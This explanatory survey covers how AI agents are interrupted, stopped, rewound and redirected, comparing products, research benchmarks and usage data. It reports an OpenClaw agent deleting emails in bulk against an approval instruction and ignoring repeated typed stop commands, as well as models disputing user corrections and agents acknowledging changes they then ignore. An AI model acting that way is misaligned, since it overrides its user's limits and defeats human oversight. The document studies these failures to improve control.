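Current products let users type an ordinary sentence instead of a complete step, and differ mainly in when the model receives it. The table compares Claude Code and Codex with five other systems. The sources for those five are xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*, GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK*, OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, Replit's documentation and a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*. The Copilot SDK is a toolkit for developers. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. The Codex and OpenClaw entries describe those products as of May 2026.

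| System | Usual treatment of a message | Faster option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reaches the model when the running tool calls finish | Ctrl+Enter moves the running work to the background if possible, and otherwise interrupts the turn |
| Codex | Enter adds it to the current turn, and Tab saves it for the next | None listed |
| xAI's terminal agent | Waits for the turn to end | Ctrl+Enter cancels the turn and sends the message |
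| Copilot SDK | Waits for the turn to end | "Immediate" mode adds it before the next model call |
| Cursor | Waits for the turn to end | Ctrl+Enter, or Cmd+Enter on a Mac, sends it at once |
| OpenClaw | Reaches the model before its next call | "Interrupt" mode aborts the run and starts on the new message |
| Replit | Joins a queue | Pause stops the work and lets the user send a message ahead of the queue |

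A message that waits for the turn to end may arrive too late to correct anything. If a traveller types "try another airline", an agent with permission to book could buy the ticket and reserve the hotel before the model reads the message. Queueing is safer for an extra task, such as writing a packing list once the trip is booked.

Even a message sent into the current turn often has to wait for a tool call to finish. OpenClaw waits for a running call to return its result before adding the user's message, so the conversation keeps each result next to the request that produced it. The Copilot SDK also lets a tool call finish once the agent has committed to it. If the turn ends before the model receives the user's message, the SDK moves the message to the front of the queue for the next turn.

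Pressing Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code sends a message without waiting for the current step to finish, and the work in progress isn't necessarily lost. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a software test is running, it continues in the background while the model reads the message in the same turn. If the model is only writing a reply, Claude Code interrupts it and sends the message next.

GitHub recommends queueing most messages and saving redirection for when the agent is doing the wrong thing. It advises developers to keep corrections short and warns that sending several in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. It suggests aborting the turn and starting again if the change of direction is large. GitHub gives no measurements to support this advice.

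### Stopping, pausing and skipping ahead

The key that stops one agent may do something else in another. Escape interrupts Claude Code, but in xAI's agent it never cancels a running turn and only displays a reminder to press Ctrl+C. If the user has started typing a message, the first Ctrl+C clears the text and a second stops the agent. OpenAI lists Ctrl+C as a way to close the whole session in Codex.

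Stopping a turn doesn't always leave the agent idle. When the user presses Escape in Claude Code, the program sends any queued messages right away. A user who queued "now book the hotel" and then pressed Escape because of a problem with the flight would stop the flight search but start the hotel booking. To prevent this, the user can press the up arrow first to take back the queued message. OpenClaw's stop command stops the current turn and keeps queued prompts from running.

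In January 2026, Google added an "Answer now" button to its Gemini chatbot app. The button ends the model's reasoning and produces an answer immediately. Accounts differ on which model writes that answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, as saying that the app uses Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* reported that the button doesn't switch models. Woodward's account is more direct. If it is right, a user who skips the wait loses the remaining reasoning and the stronger model.

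A user can redirect a model without stopping its reasoning. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described how users could add instructions while the model was thinking.

### Doing a step by hand

In a coding agent, the closest equivalent to Hua's typed step is a command the user runs directly. In Claude Code and Codex, the user types an exclamation mark followed by the command, and the program adds the result to the conversation. If the agent keeps running a software test with the wrong settings, the user can run it correctly and let the agent continue from the output. The model then has the actual result, whereas in Hua's system it has only the user's entry until the program carries out that step.

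Claude Code holds such a command until the turn ends, so a user who wants to run it immediately has to interrupt the agent first. The command usually runs outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that limits what Claude's own commands can change. Codex still applies its sandbox and approval settings to these commands.

With a browser agent, taking over the page serves the same purpose and suits steps that are easier to do than to describe.

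### Going back to an earlier step

Hua's system could not return to an earlier state, but several current agents can. Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each user prompt by saving the project's files. From the rewind menu, the user can choose an earlier prompt and restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files keeps what the agent has learned from the failed attempt, while restoring only the conversation keeps the edits but removes the discussion that led to them. Anthropic keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints.

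The menu lists the user's prompts rather than the agent's steps. If the agent responds to one prompt with 80 good edits and then a bad one, rewinding to that prompt discards all 81. Codex similarly lets the user edit an earlier message and continue from there as a separate branch.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which lets the user select any earlier action, create a new branch from it and give the agent different instructions. It works with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and turns the agent's trace into a diagram the user can edit. Each point represents an action. Larger points mark actions that took longer, more solid points mark those that used more tokens, and red points mark those that failed. When the user creates a new branch, the old one remains visible in grey for comparison.

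Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents before designing it. When an agent went wrong, these users disliked both of their usual options, because letting it continue could spread the error and starting over threw away good work.

In one example, a user asked for a web app that suggests meals. The agent planned the features well but built the app in a visual style the user didn't like. The user branched off just before the building began and told the agent to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent still had the earlier discussion of features, and it asked several questions about style before writing any code.

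Twenty people with experience using coding agents then answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, including where an error occurred and what caused it. Each person saw five runs in VibeTrace and five in OpenCode's ordinary log, with the formats swapped between two versions of the questionnaire. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for time).

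This is good evidence that the diagram makes a trace easier to read. But nobody in the study changed a run, so the study can't show that editing the trace leads to better results. Each question also directed people to something specific, while a user watching an agent has to notice the problem unprompted.

Eight expert users tried VibeTrace's editing features, first on two set tasks and later in their own work. They rated its usability at 85.9 out of 100 on average, and six of them spent most of their time on the diagram. This part of the research did not compare VibeTrace with another interface.

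Yan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from corrections. VibeTrace turned feedback on 30 programming tasks into written advice, which the agent then used on 20 other tasks. Over five runs of each task, the agent succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts with the advice and 65 of 100 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average cost per task fell by 15.5%.

A program gave the feedback in that test. Whenever the benchmark's tests rejected a solution, the program branched the run and added a standard hint to look for the root cause and make a minimal fix. A real user can give a more specific hint, but first has to discover that the solution is wrong.

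### What remains after a stop

Neither a new branch nor a stop can undo what the agent has already done in other programs or on other people's computers.

Stopping a tool call can leave its work half finished. If an agent is renaming 200 files and the user stops it after 120, the project has a mix of old and new names. A stopped web request is harder to assess. If the user stops an agent while it is booking a flight, the airline may have received the booking even though the confirmation never reached the agent. A user who tries again could buy two tickets, so it is safer to check the airline account first.

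Background processes can also keep running after the turn that started them ends. In a local Claude Code session, a background command runs until it finishes, someone stops it or the session closes. However, if another agent started the command while the main agent was waiting for that agent to finish, the command ends when that agent's run ends, even if the user interrupted the run. OpenClaw requires a separate command to end a background process. So if a user stops an agent because it is slowing down the computer, the program causing the slowdown may still be running.

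Claude Code's rewind restores files that the agent edited with its editing tools, but not files that a shell command changed or deleted. It also can't undo most edits by subagents, which are helpers that do part of the main agent's work. Anthropic recommends a version control system, such as Git, for permanent records, and Git is also the way to undo those subagent edits.

Speculative planning can have effects the user may not know about. In the four-step example, the screen shows only the first draft at 5 seconds, but the program has already carried out the second one too. If the user replaces the first step, the program discards the second without showing it, even if it was a purchase.

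### When a typed stop request fails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. According to her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the conversation, lost her instruction in the process, and began deleting emails in bulk. *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes her account and describes her screenshots.

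Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer it was running on. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she wrote that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

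The public evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the event cautiously, as a report that the agent tried to delete emails despite commands to stop. It is unclear how many emails Yue lost.

It is also uncertain why her messages failed. The program may have treated them as ordinary text and left them waiting, or the model may have read them and carried on. The release notes for test version 2026.2.24, which came out just after the incident, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among new phrases that stop the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). This suggests that the program had not recognised at least two of Yue's messages as stop commands, but it doesn't prove that this was why they failed.

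OpenClaw's current list includes all three of the phrases she typed, as well as "halt", "please stop" and versions in several other languages. The phrase has to be the whole message. This prevents a request like "stop at the second hotel" from ending the run, but a sentence like "stop deleting my emails", which people in a hurry are likely to write, may reach the model as an ordinary message.

A stop button avoids this problem because the program can halt the run without interpreting a sentence or waiting for the model to read it. The user also has to be able to reach the button. Yue could give the agent work from her phone, but she had to run to another device to stop it.

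### The EU's stop-button rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can step in or interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The procedure must halt the system in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions.

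These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, while one that books flights or writes ordinary software usually would not. The words "safe state" are especially important for agents. If a hiring agent has sent 40 of 200 rejection emails when someone notices it used the wrong criteria, a button that only stops the model could leave a background program sending the other 160.

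## What a model does after it is interrupted

Stopping an agent depends mostly on the program that runs it, but redirecting the agent also depends on the model. When the user's message arrives, the model has half-finished reasoning, and perhaps a half-completed web form, from the old request, and it has to work out which parts still apply.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied interruptions that arrive while a model is still thinking. They used school word problems, harder mathematics, including questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and programming problems from the LiveCodeBench test. OpenAI's GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average per programming problem, long enough for a user to lose patience.

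The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Further tests used GPT-OSS-120B, versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Nemotron 3 Nano. The researchers needed to edit the reasoning itself, so they chose models that are free to download. Much stronger models have since appeared.

For each problem, the researchers did the following:

1. They let the model finish and recorded its reasoning.
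2. They cut the record after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
3. They added an interruption at the cut and had the model continue from there.
4. They checked the new answer and counted how much the model wrote after the cut.

An ordinary run turns a question *q* into reasoning *r* and an answer *a*. An interrupted run starts from the question *q*, the first fraction *X* of *r*, and the interruption *i*, and produces new reasoning *r*′ and a new answer *a*′. The main measure, *A*ᵢ(*X*), is the probability that *a*′ is right.

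The researchers tried three interruptions:

- "Answer now" closes the model's reasoning and makes it write an answer, much as the button in Google's Gemini app does. A stricter version also writes the opening of the answer, such as the box that holds the result of a maths problem.
- "Hurry up" tells the model that the user is short of time but lets it keep reasoning.
- "Here is new information" changes the problem.

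### Reasoning that leaks into the answer

When told to answer immediately, models generally did better the more of their reasoning they had finished. On AIME, interruption hurt performance most on problems of medium difficulty. It had little effect on problems that needed little reasoning or were so hard that the model usually failed anyway.

When models were interrupted early on AIME and LiveCodeBench, some answers were up to ten times as long as usual because the models kept reasoning inside them. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In a programming task about whether closing a road would lengthen the shortest route between two places, one model wrote part of a program and then tried one rule after another in the comments, at one point adding "So I'm stuck again". The stricter interruption made little difference to programming answers, because the model could always reason in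 the comments. It shortened answers to maths problems but made them less accurate.

In another kind of leakage, the model keeps reasoning after it gives an answer. In one question, Caroline is three times as old as Ben, and Ben is twice as old as Chris, who is 4. The small model Qwen3-1.7B first gave Caroline's age as 12, which is wrong, then wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, 24.

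Because reasoning can leak into the answer, telling a model to "answer now" may save less time than the user expects. Research charts that plot accuracy against reasoning length can also be misleading, because they leave out the leaked reasoning.

Stopping a model early loses little accuracy if the program picks the right moment. The system in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) checks a model's intermediate answers and stops the reasoning once it accepts one. On 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, while the number of right answers fell from 654 to 652. The system stopped the reasoning early on 369 questions and accepted a wrong answer on 25 of them, but further reasoning would have corrected only two. But a user who stops a model manually usually can't tell whether it has reached an answer yet.

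### Panic

The "hurry up" message had little effect on accuracy on easy problems, but reduced it by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench. In most of the new errors, the model had stopped reasoning almost as soon as the message arrived. Wu and colleagues label this behaviour "panic". They count a run as panic if the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining text allowance. When they labelled 50 runs by hand, their labels matched this rule 90% of the time.

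In one example, Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. GPT-OSS had already counted the 115 draws when the message arrived. It wrote that it had everything it needed, stopped reasoning, set up the right fraction and incorrectly simplified it to 1/105.

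GPT-OSS-20B panicked more than the other two main models. The table shows how often it did so at each cut point.

| Reasoning finished when the message arrived | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

On AIME, the risk is therefore greatest early, when hurrying could save the most time. A late message is safer but may not save any time. At the 90% mark, models sometimes wrote more than they would have uninterrupted, because they added text reflecting on the message.

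Panic was more common in a larger model and with briefer reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B had a panic rate of 52.8%, compared with 30.7% for the 20B version. Qwen3-8B's panic rate on AIME at the 30% mark was 13.1% when it reasoned in short notes, a method called Chain of Draft, compared with 3.8% when it reasoned in its normal style.

### Doubt about new information

For the third interruption, GPT-5 altered each problem and wrote a correction that restored the original. The researchers checked every pair and rewrote the poor ones. In one altered programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the correction changes the minimum to 1.

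Accuracy fell by up to 60% when such corrections came late. The models often noticed the correction but then disputed it. In the band problem, one model kept returning to the original wording and comparing it with the user's message, as if the message might be wrong. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt, although the doubt is about the user's correction. It happened even though the models' initial instructions were to expect updates.

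Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates when the cut was at 30%. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of 50 runs. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed little of it.

The same habit can be useful when the inserted text is wrong or irrelevant. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models mostly still reached the right answer after researchers tampered with their reasoning by inserting helpful, neutral or misleading text. Tampering did more harm early in the reasoning, while corrections did more harm late. This may be because models recover from odd text by going back to the original question, which works well unless the user has just changed that question.

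Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by surrounding the correction with a few sentences in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", and ending with a lead-in to the updated reasoning. This removed the problem on the two easier maths sets. It helped less on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3 remained fragile on programming tasks. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter. Sending the correction as an ordinary user message worked slightly worse than inserting it into the reasoning with these sentences, but better than inserting it without them.

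A product that used this repair would have to verify who wrote the message. If a program attached the same assurance to text from a web page, it would present a stranger's instructions as trustworthy.

Model size matters more for corrections than for the other two interruptions. With the added sentences, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B coped well on the easier maths, but Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its normal accuracy. It is harder to tell how the strongest commercial models behave, because their makers don't let outsiders edit the hidden reasoning. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-Mini with its reasoning switched off and had it write its thoughts as part of the answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was also much weaker in this mode, so the test provides little evidence about its normal behaviour.

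### Continuing or starting again

An alternative to correcting a model partway through its reasoning is to stop it and ask again. Suppose a problem takes *T* tokens of reasoning and the correction arrives after a fraction *X* of them. Starting again uses *XT* + *T* tokens. Continuing uses *XT* + *L*, where *L* is the number of tokens the model writes after the correction, so continuing uses fewer tokens whenever *L* is less than *T*.

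In most of the tests, continuing after a correction was better than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its original reasoning in total, even when the correction came at the 90% mark. Starting again at that point would have taken about 190%. Its accuracy also stayed level wherever the correction came.

The choice between continuing and restarting is less clear on AIME, where models that continued were still less accurate than usual, even with the repair. Restarting gives the model the corrected problem from the beginning, which should restore its normal accuracy. When a hard problem is corrected late, restarting may be worth the extra tokens.

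### Changing the request during a web task

An agent interrupted while using a website has to correct its earlier actions on the site as well as its reasoning. Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench to test this with interruptions that add to, revise or retract the user's request. It has 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website: a shop, the shop's management pages, a forum, a code-sharing site and a map.

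Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request so that it lacked a detail, contained a wrong one or included an unnecessary one, and then wrote a message correcting the request. The researchers reviewed the results. In the main tests, the agent first carried out the whole faulty request. The program then replayed the first 60% of the agent's actions, delivered the message and let the agent continue.

The benchmark measures how quickly agents adapt with a success curve:

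SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ 𝟙[*τ*ᵢ ≤ *k*].

*N* is the number of tasks, and *τ*ᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message to complete task *i*. The bracket is 1 if the agent succeeds within *k* actions and 0 otherwise, so SR(*k*) is the share of tasks completed within *k* actions. With additions, Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. The other models' curves also flattened after about 10 actions, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't adapt later.

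The next table gives the final success rates without and with the message, calculated from the published counts. In both cases, success means doing what the user wanted in the end.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
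| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The three kinds of message differ mainly in how far an agent gets without them. An agent with an unnecessary restriction can still find the right answer fairly often, but one with a wrong date or product almost never does. After the message arrives, each model does about equally well with all three kinds. All six models are now out of date.

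Additions barely changed the number of actions but made the agents write more. The average increase ranged from 38 tokens for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku. On the 52 tasks that the message turned from failure into success, Haiku used 2.3 fewer actions and only 331 more tokens. Most of its extra writing came on the 99 tasks it failed with or without the message, where it added an average of 2,624 tokens. Additions also turned one to five successes per model into failures.

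In a further test, the opening request had several faults, and up to three messages corrected them. Opus 4.5 succeeded at 5% of tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The researchers had made every message necessary for the right answer, so an agent that received none was working on the wrong task. The rise therefore shows that the agent can use information that arrives late, but not whether the interruption itself helps or harms. Testing that would also have required runs in which the agent had the full request from the start.

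Agents may find it harder to combine several messages than to use one. After three messages, the agent has the complete request, as it does after the single message in the main tests. But Opus 4.5 succeeded at 42% of tasks with three messages, compared with 52–55% with one, and DeepSeek at 21%, compared with 26–30%. This is weak evidence, because Haiku and Sonnet showed no such drop and the requests differed from those in the main tests.

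One map task shows how a redirection can fail. The user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had opened the directions page, filled in the starting point and clicked "Go", the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum across the river. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the "From" field and recalculated the routes before answering. A user who saw only the acknowledgement would have thought both runs were going well.

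### The same request, given late

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that InterruptBench lacks, using models from late 2026. In its 181 web tasks, the user's wishes change during the run. Some changes are conditional, such as when a traveller who wanted a daytime flight will accept an overnight one if it saves more than $150.

*DynaRev* also criticises interrupting every agent at the same percentage of its run. It sends a message when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing its first search results. On average, agents first reached that stage 57% of the way through a run, close to InterruptBench's 60%. But for the same task, the earliest and latest agents typically differed by 36 percentage points. A message sent at a fixed 60% could therefore reach one agent after its search and another before it.

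Even current models often met only some of the requirements. Gemini 3.8 Flash met the most, 73.5% on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 68.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully completed the most tasks, 43.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol came last on both measures, with 59.8% and 28.2%, but it took by far the fewest actions. A requirement counted as unmet if the agent finished before the message was due, which may have penalised quick agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also helped to build the tasks and judged the results, so small differences between it and the others deserve little weight.

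Zhang and colleagues used 30 tasks with additions only to compare giving the agent everything at the start with revealing it gradually. The table shows the effect of revealing it gradually.

| Model | Navigation: requirements met (points) | Navigation: actions | Research: requirements met (points) | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +16.1 | +8.5 | +11.5 | −12.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +7.9 | −0.7 | +12.2 | +4.9 |
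| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −13.3 | +12.5 | +10.8 | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −2.5 | +9.1 | −3.5 | +6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −10.7 | +14.3 | −16.9 | +10.9 |

Across all the models, 32% of the results improved, 28% got worse and 40% stayed the same. Agents usually took extra actions when information came late, but the delay had no consistent effect on quality. The researchers saw in the runs that giving a request gradually could lead an agent through useful intermediate stages, or could make it redo work until it ran out of steps. Each figure in the table is based on only 15 tasks, too few to conclude that Claude should always get its instructions at the start and Qwen should not.

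Interruptions look more harmful in speech. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan et al., 2026) interrupted four voice assistants while they were talking. In a sample of 48 conversations, the assistants failed 92 times when interrupted and 55 times when allowed to finish speaking first. The choice of conversations may explain some of that gap, since the benchmark keeps only those in which at least one interrupted assistant seemed to fail. The failures resemble those of the text agents. One assistant acknowledged that the user avoided caffeine and then recommended a drink containing it. Others forgot an earlier requirement, or dealt with the interruption and never returned to the original question.

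*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) reports on ten robot-control models that received a new instruction either at the start or in the middle of a movement. They completed the new task 9.4 percentage points less often when the instruction came mid-movement, with an uncertainty range of 3.6 to 16.4 points. They seldom just carried on with the old task, which was completed instead in only four of the 38 failed mid-movement runs.

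### Keeping the work and rewriting the request

Once an agent has a new requirement, the program can let it continue or make it start over. Zhang and colleagues tried six ways of doing this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, always with a limit of 100 actions.

| What the program does when the message arrives | Requirements met | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the message and continues | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Rewrites all the instructions as one request | 71.8% | 44.9 |
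| Clears the record of earlier steps | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| Clears the record and rewrites the request | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| Clears the record and resets the browser | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| Does all three | 52.5% | 61.5 |

The best method kept the open pages and the history but replaced the series of messages with a single up-to-date request. For the Norfolk trip, the agent would read only that the return is on Sunday, instead of having to combine "return on Saturday" with a later "make that Sunday". Resetting the browser worked worst, since the agent had to repeat its searches and sometimes ran out of actions. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that unfinished reasoning is usually worth keeping if the model is told clearly what has changed. The *DynaRev* test covers only one model, though, and others may handle a series of messages better.

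An appropriate immediate response to a message is weak evidence that the agent will follow it to the end. The five models responded appropriately right after 67–69% of messages. Claude Opus 5.5 met 67.7% of the requirements in a message when it did so and 62.8% when it didn't. Some agents started well but broke the new rule later. Others checked a condition correctly but failed to act on it, for example by choosing a more expensive item after finding that a cheaper one had become acceptable.

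Some corrections last longer than others. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) analyses 178 messages that one researcher used to steer AI agents over five weeks. The agents kept following rules, but the researcher had to keep repeating points that called for judgement. The researcher advised them to read the literature while waiting for experiments in eight messages on six days, and they still didn't do so consistently. This is one person's experience with one project, but it suggests that a user who wants a lasting change should phrase it as a rule.

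### Training models to handle interruptions

The added sentences and the rewritten requests both work around a model that learned to answer complete questions. Wu and colleagues suggest interrupting models during training as well, with rewards for right answers and penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt, but they left this for future work. The penalties would need care, because a model that learned never to question an update would also accept a user's mistakes.

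A similar robotics study, *DeRail* (2026), describes robots that keep following their old path after the instruction changes, because what they see still fits the old task. The researchers first used a method that needs no training to pull the robots away from that path, then trained them on the corrected runs that succeeded. This worked better than training on the same number of successful runs without the correction, and it also helped when the instruction changed later than in any training run. The result is encouraging for agents, but a robot's path is much simpler to correct than a chain of reasoning about flights and budgets. *CALVIN-MAX* also found that few robots finished the old task, so the problem may depend on the model.

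Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a model trained from scratch with interruption as part of its basic design. The model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, so it can process the user's speech while it is speaking. A second model does the long reasoning and tool use in the background, and the first passes on the second model's results when they fit the conversation.

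The company reports a score of 77.8 on a test of how voice models handle interruptions and other overlapping speech, compared with 54.3 for the best rival. On spoken tasks that need tools, its model succeeded 68% of the time and the best rival 58%. On a test of following instructions over a long conversation, it scored 43.4%, below the 48.5% for OpenAI's voice model at its highest reasoning setting. The models differ in many ways besides their training on interruptions, so it's impossible to tell from these scores how much that training contributed. Scores on the overlap test also depend mostly on good timing, and as Modi and colleagues point out, a model can stop talking at the right moment and still reason from the old request.

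Since GPT-5.4, ChatGPT has let users redirect a model while it is thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives no figures for how well the model follows new instructions given this way, and doesn't say whether OpenAI trained the model on them.

Other designs leave the model as it is and change how new information reaches it. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) presents a way for existing models to think, answer and take in new information at the same time, without extra training. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026), which is designed for voice agents, instead never adds new information to reasoning that has already begun. At regular intervals, the program starts a new round of reasoning with everything the user has said so far, while earlier rounds finish. The model therefore never has to revise its reasoning partway through a round, which could otherwise lead it to doubt itself. But an earlier round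 can still request a search based on what the user wanted a moment ago, so later rounds have to sort out which results still matter.

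## When and why people interrupt agents

Users let most agent turns run to the end. When they interrupt, it is usually because the agent is doing the wrong thing, although delay is also a common reason.

### How often people interrupt

Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions, including turns that users interrupted. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

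People who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let every action run without approval more often, in over 40% of sessions for people with 750 sessions, compared with roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50.

Anthropic thinks experienced users interrupt agents more often because they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, while new users approve each action and can refuse a bad one before it starts. This is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default setting at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. The two groups may also differ in more than experience, because people who gave up after a few sessions never reached the experienced group. The default setting has since changed, so today's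 new users may interrupt more often than those in the study.

The rise in interruptions, which The Decoder described as slight, is only four percentage points, but it nearly doubles the per-turn rate. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If each turn had the same independent chance of being interrupted, the chance of at least one interruption in such a session would rise from 19% to 31%.

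Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the rise among experienced users, because a session with fewer turns can have fewer interventions even if people interrupt a larger share of them. Claude Code and its models also changed during those months, so fewer interventions may not be why the results improved.

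An outside study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), found a similar interruption rate. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the median turn lasted about 20 seconds. The interruption rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

The two studies differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, but they may have counted only questions asked through a dedicated tool, not those in ordinary text.

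Many interruptions in the SWE-chat data came just as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out. The tool call that marks this point makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users may be changing the plan before the agent edits any code. The program may also ask for approval at this point, so some of these interruptions may be refusals to approve the plan rather than attempts to stop work in progress.

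### Reasons for stepping in

Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions, along with the surrounding conversation, and group them by reason. The table lists the five common reasons Anthropic published, which cover 68% of the sample.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
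| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The 17% covers agents that were slow, stalled or did too much. An agent that writes five unwanted files in a minute does too much but isn't slow, so the share due to delay alone could be well below 17%. It could also be above 17%, if some of the people who wanted to take the next step themselves had lost patience. If the 17% applied equally to new and experienced users, these interruptions would happen between once every 120 turns and once every 65.

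Claude had to infer many of the reasons for interruptions, because someone who presses Escape doesn't have to explain why. Anthropic's researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading the users' conversations. The data also cover a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

Developers give a similar account when asked directly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They could choose several reasons for intervening:

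- 65% chose that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.
- 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach.
- 51% chose that the agent had changed more than they asked.
- 35% chose that it was about to modify files it should not touch.
- 34% chose that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Excessive use of time or budget was also an option but wasn't among the top three. The survey's percentages are shares of people, while Anthropic's are shares of interruptions, so a developer who lost patience once in a month would add as much to the survey's figure as one who loses patience every day.

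The survey also asked when agents should stop and check with the user. Among developers who had intervened because of time or budget, 63% wanted a check-in when the agent used more time or tokens than expected, compared with 20% of the others. A slow agent could report what it is waiting for and ask whether to continue, so that developers who want a check-in wouldn't have to track the time themselves.

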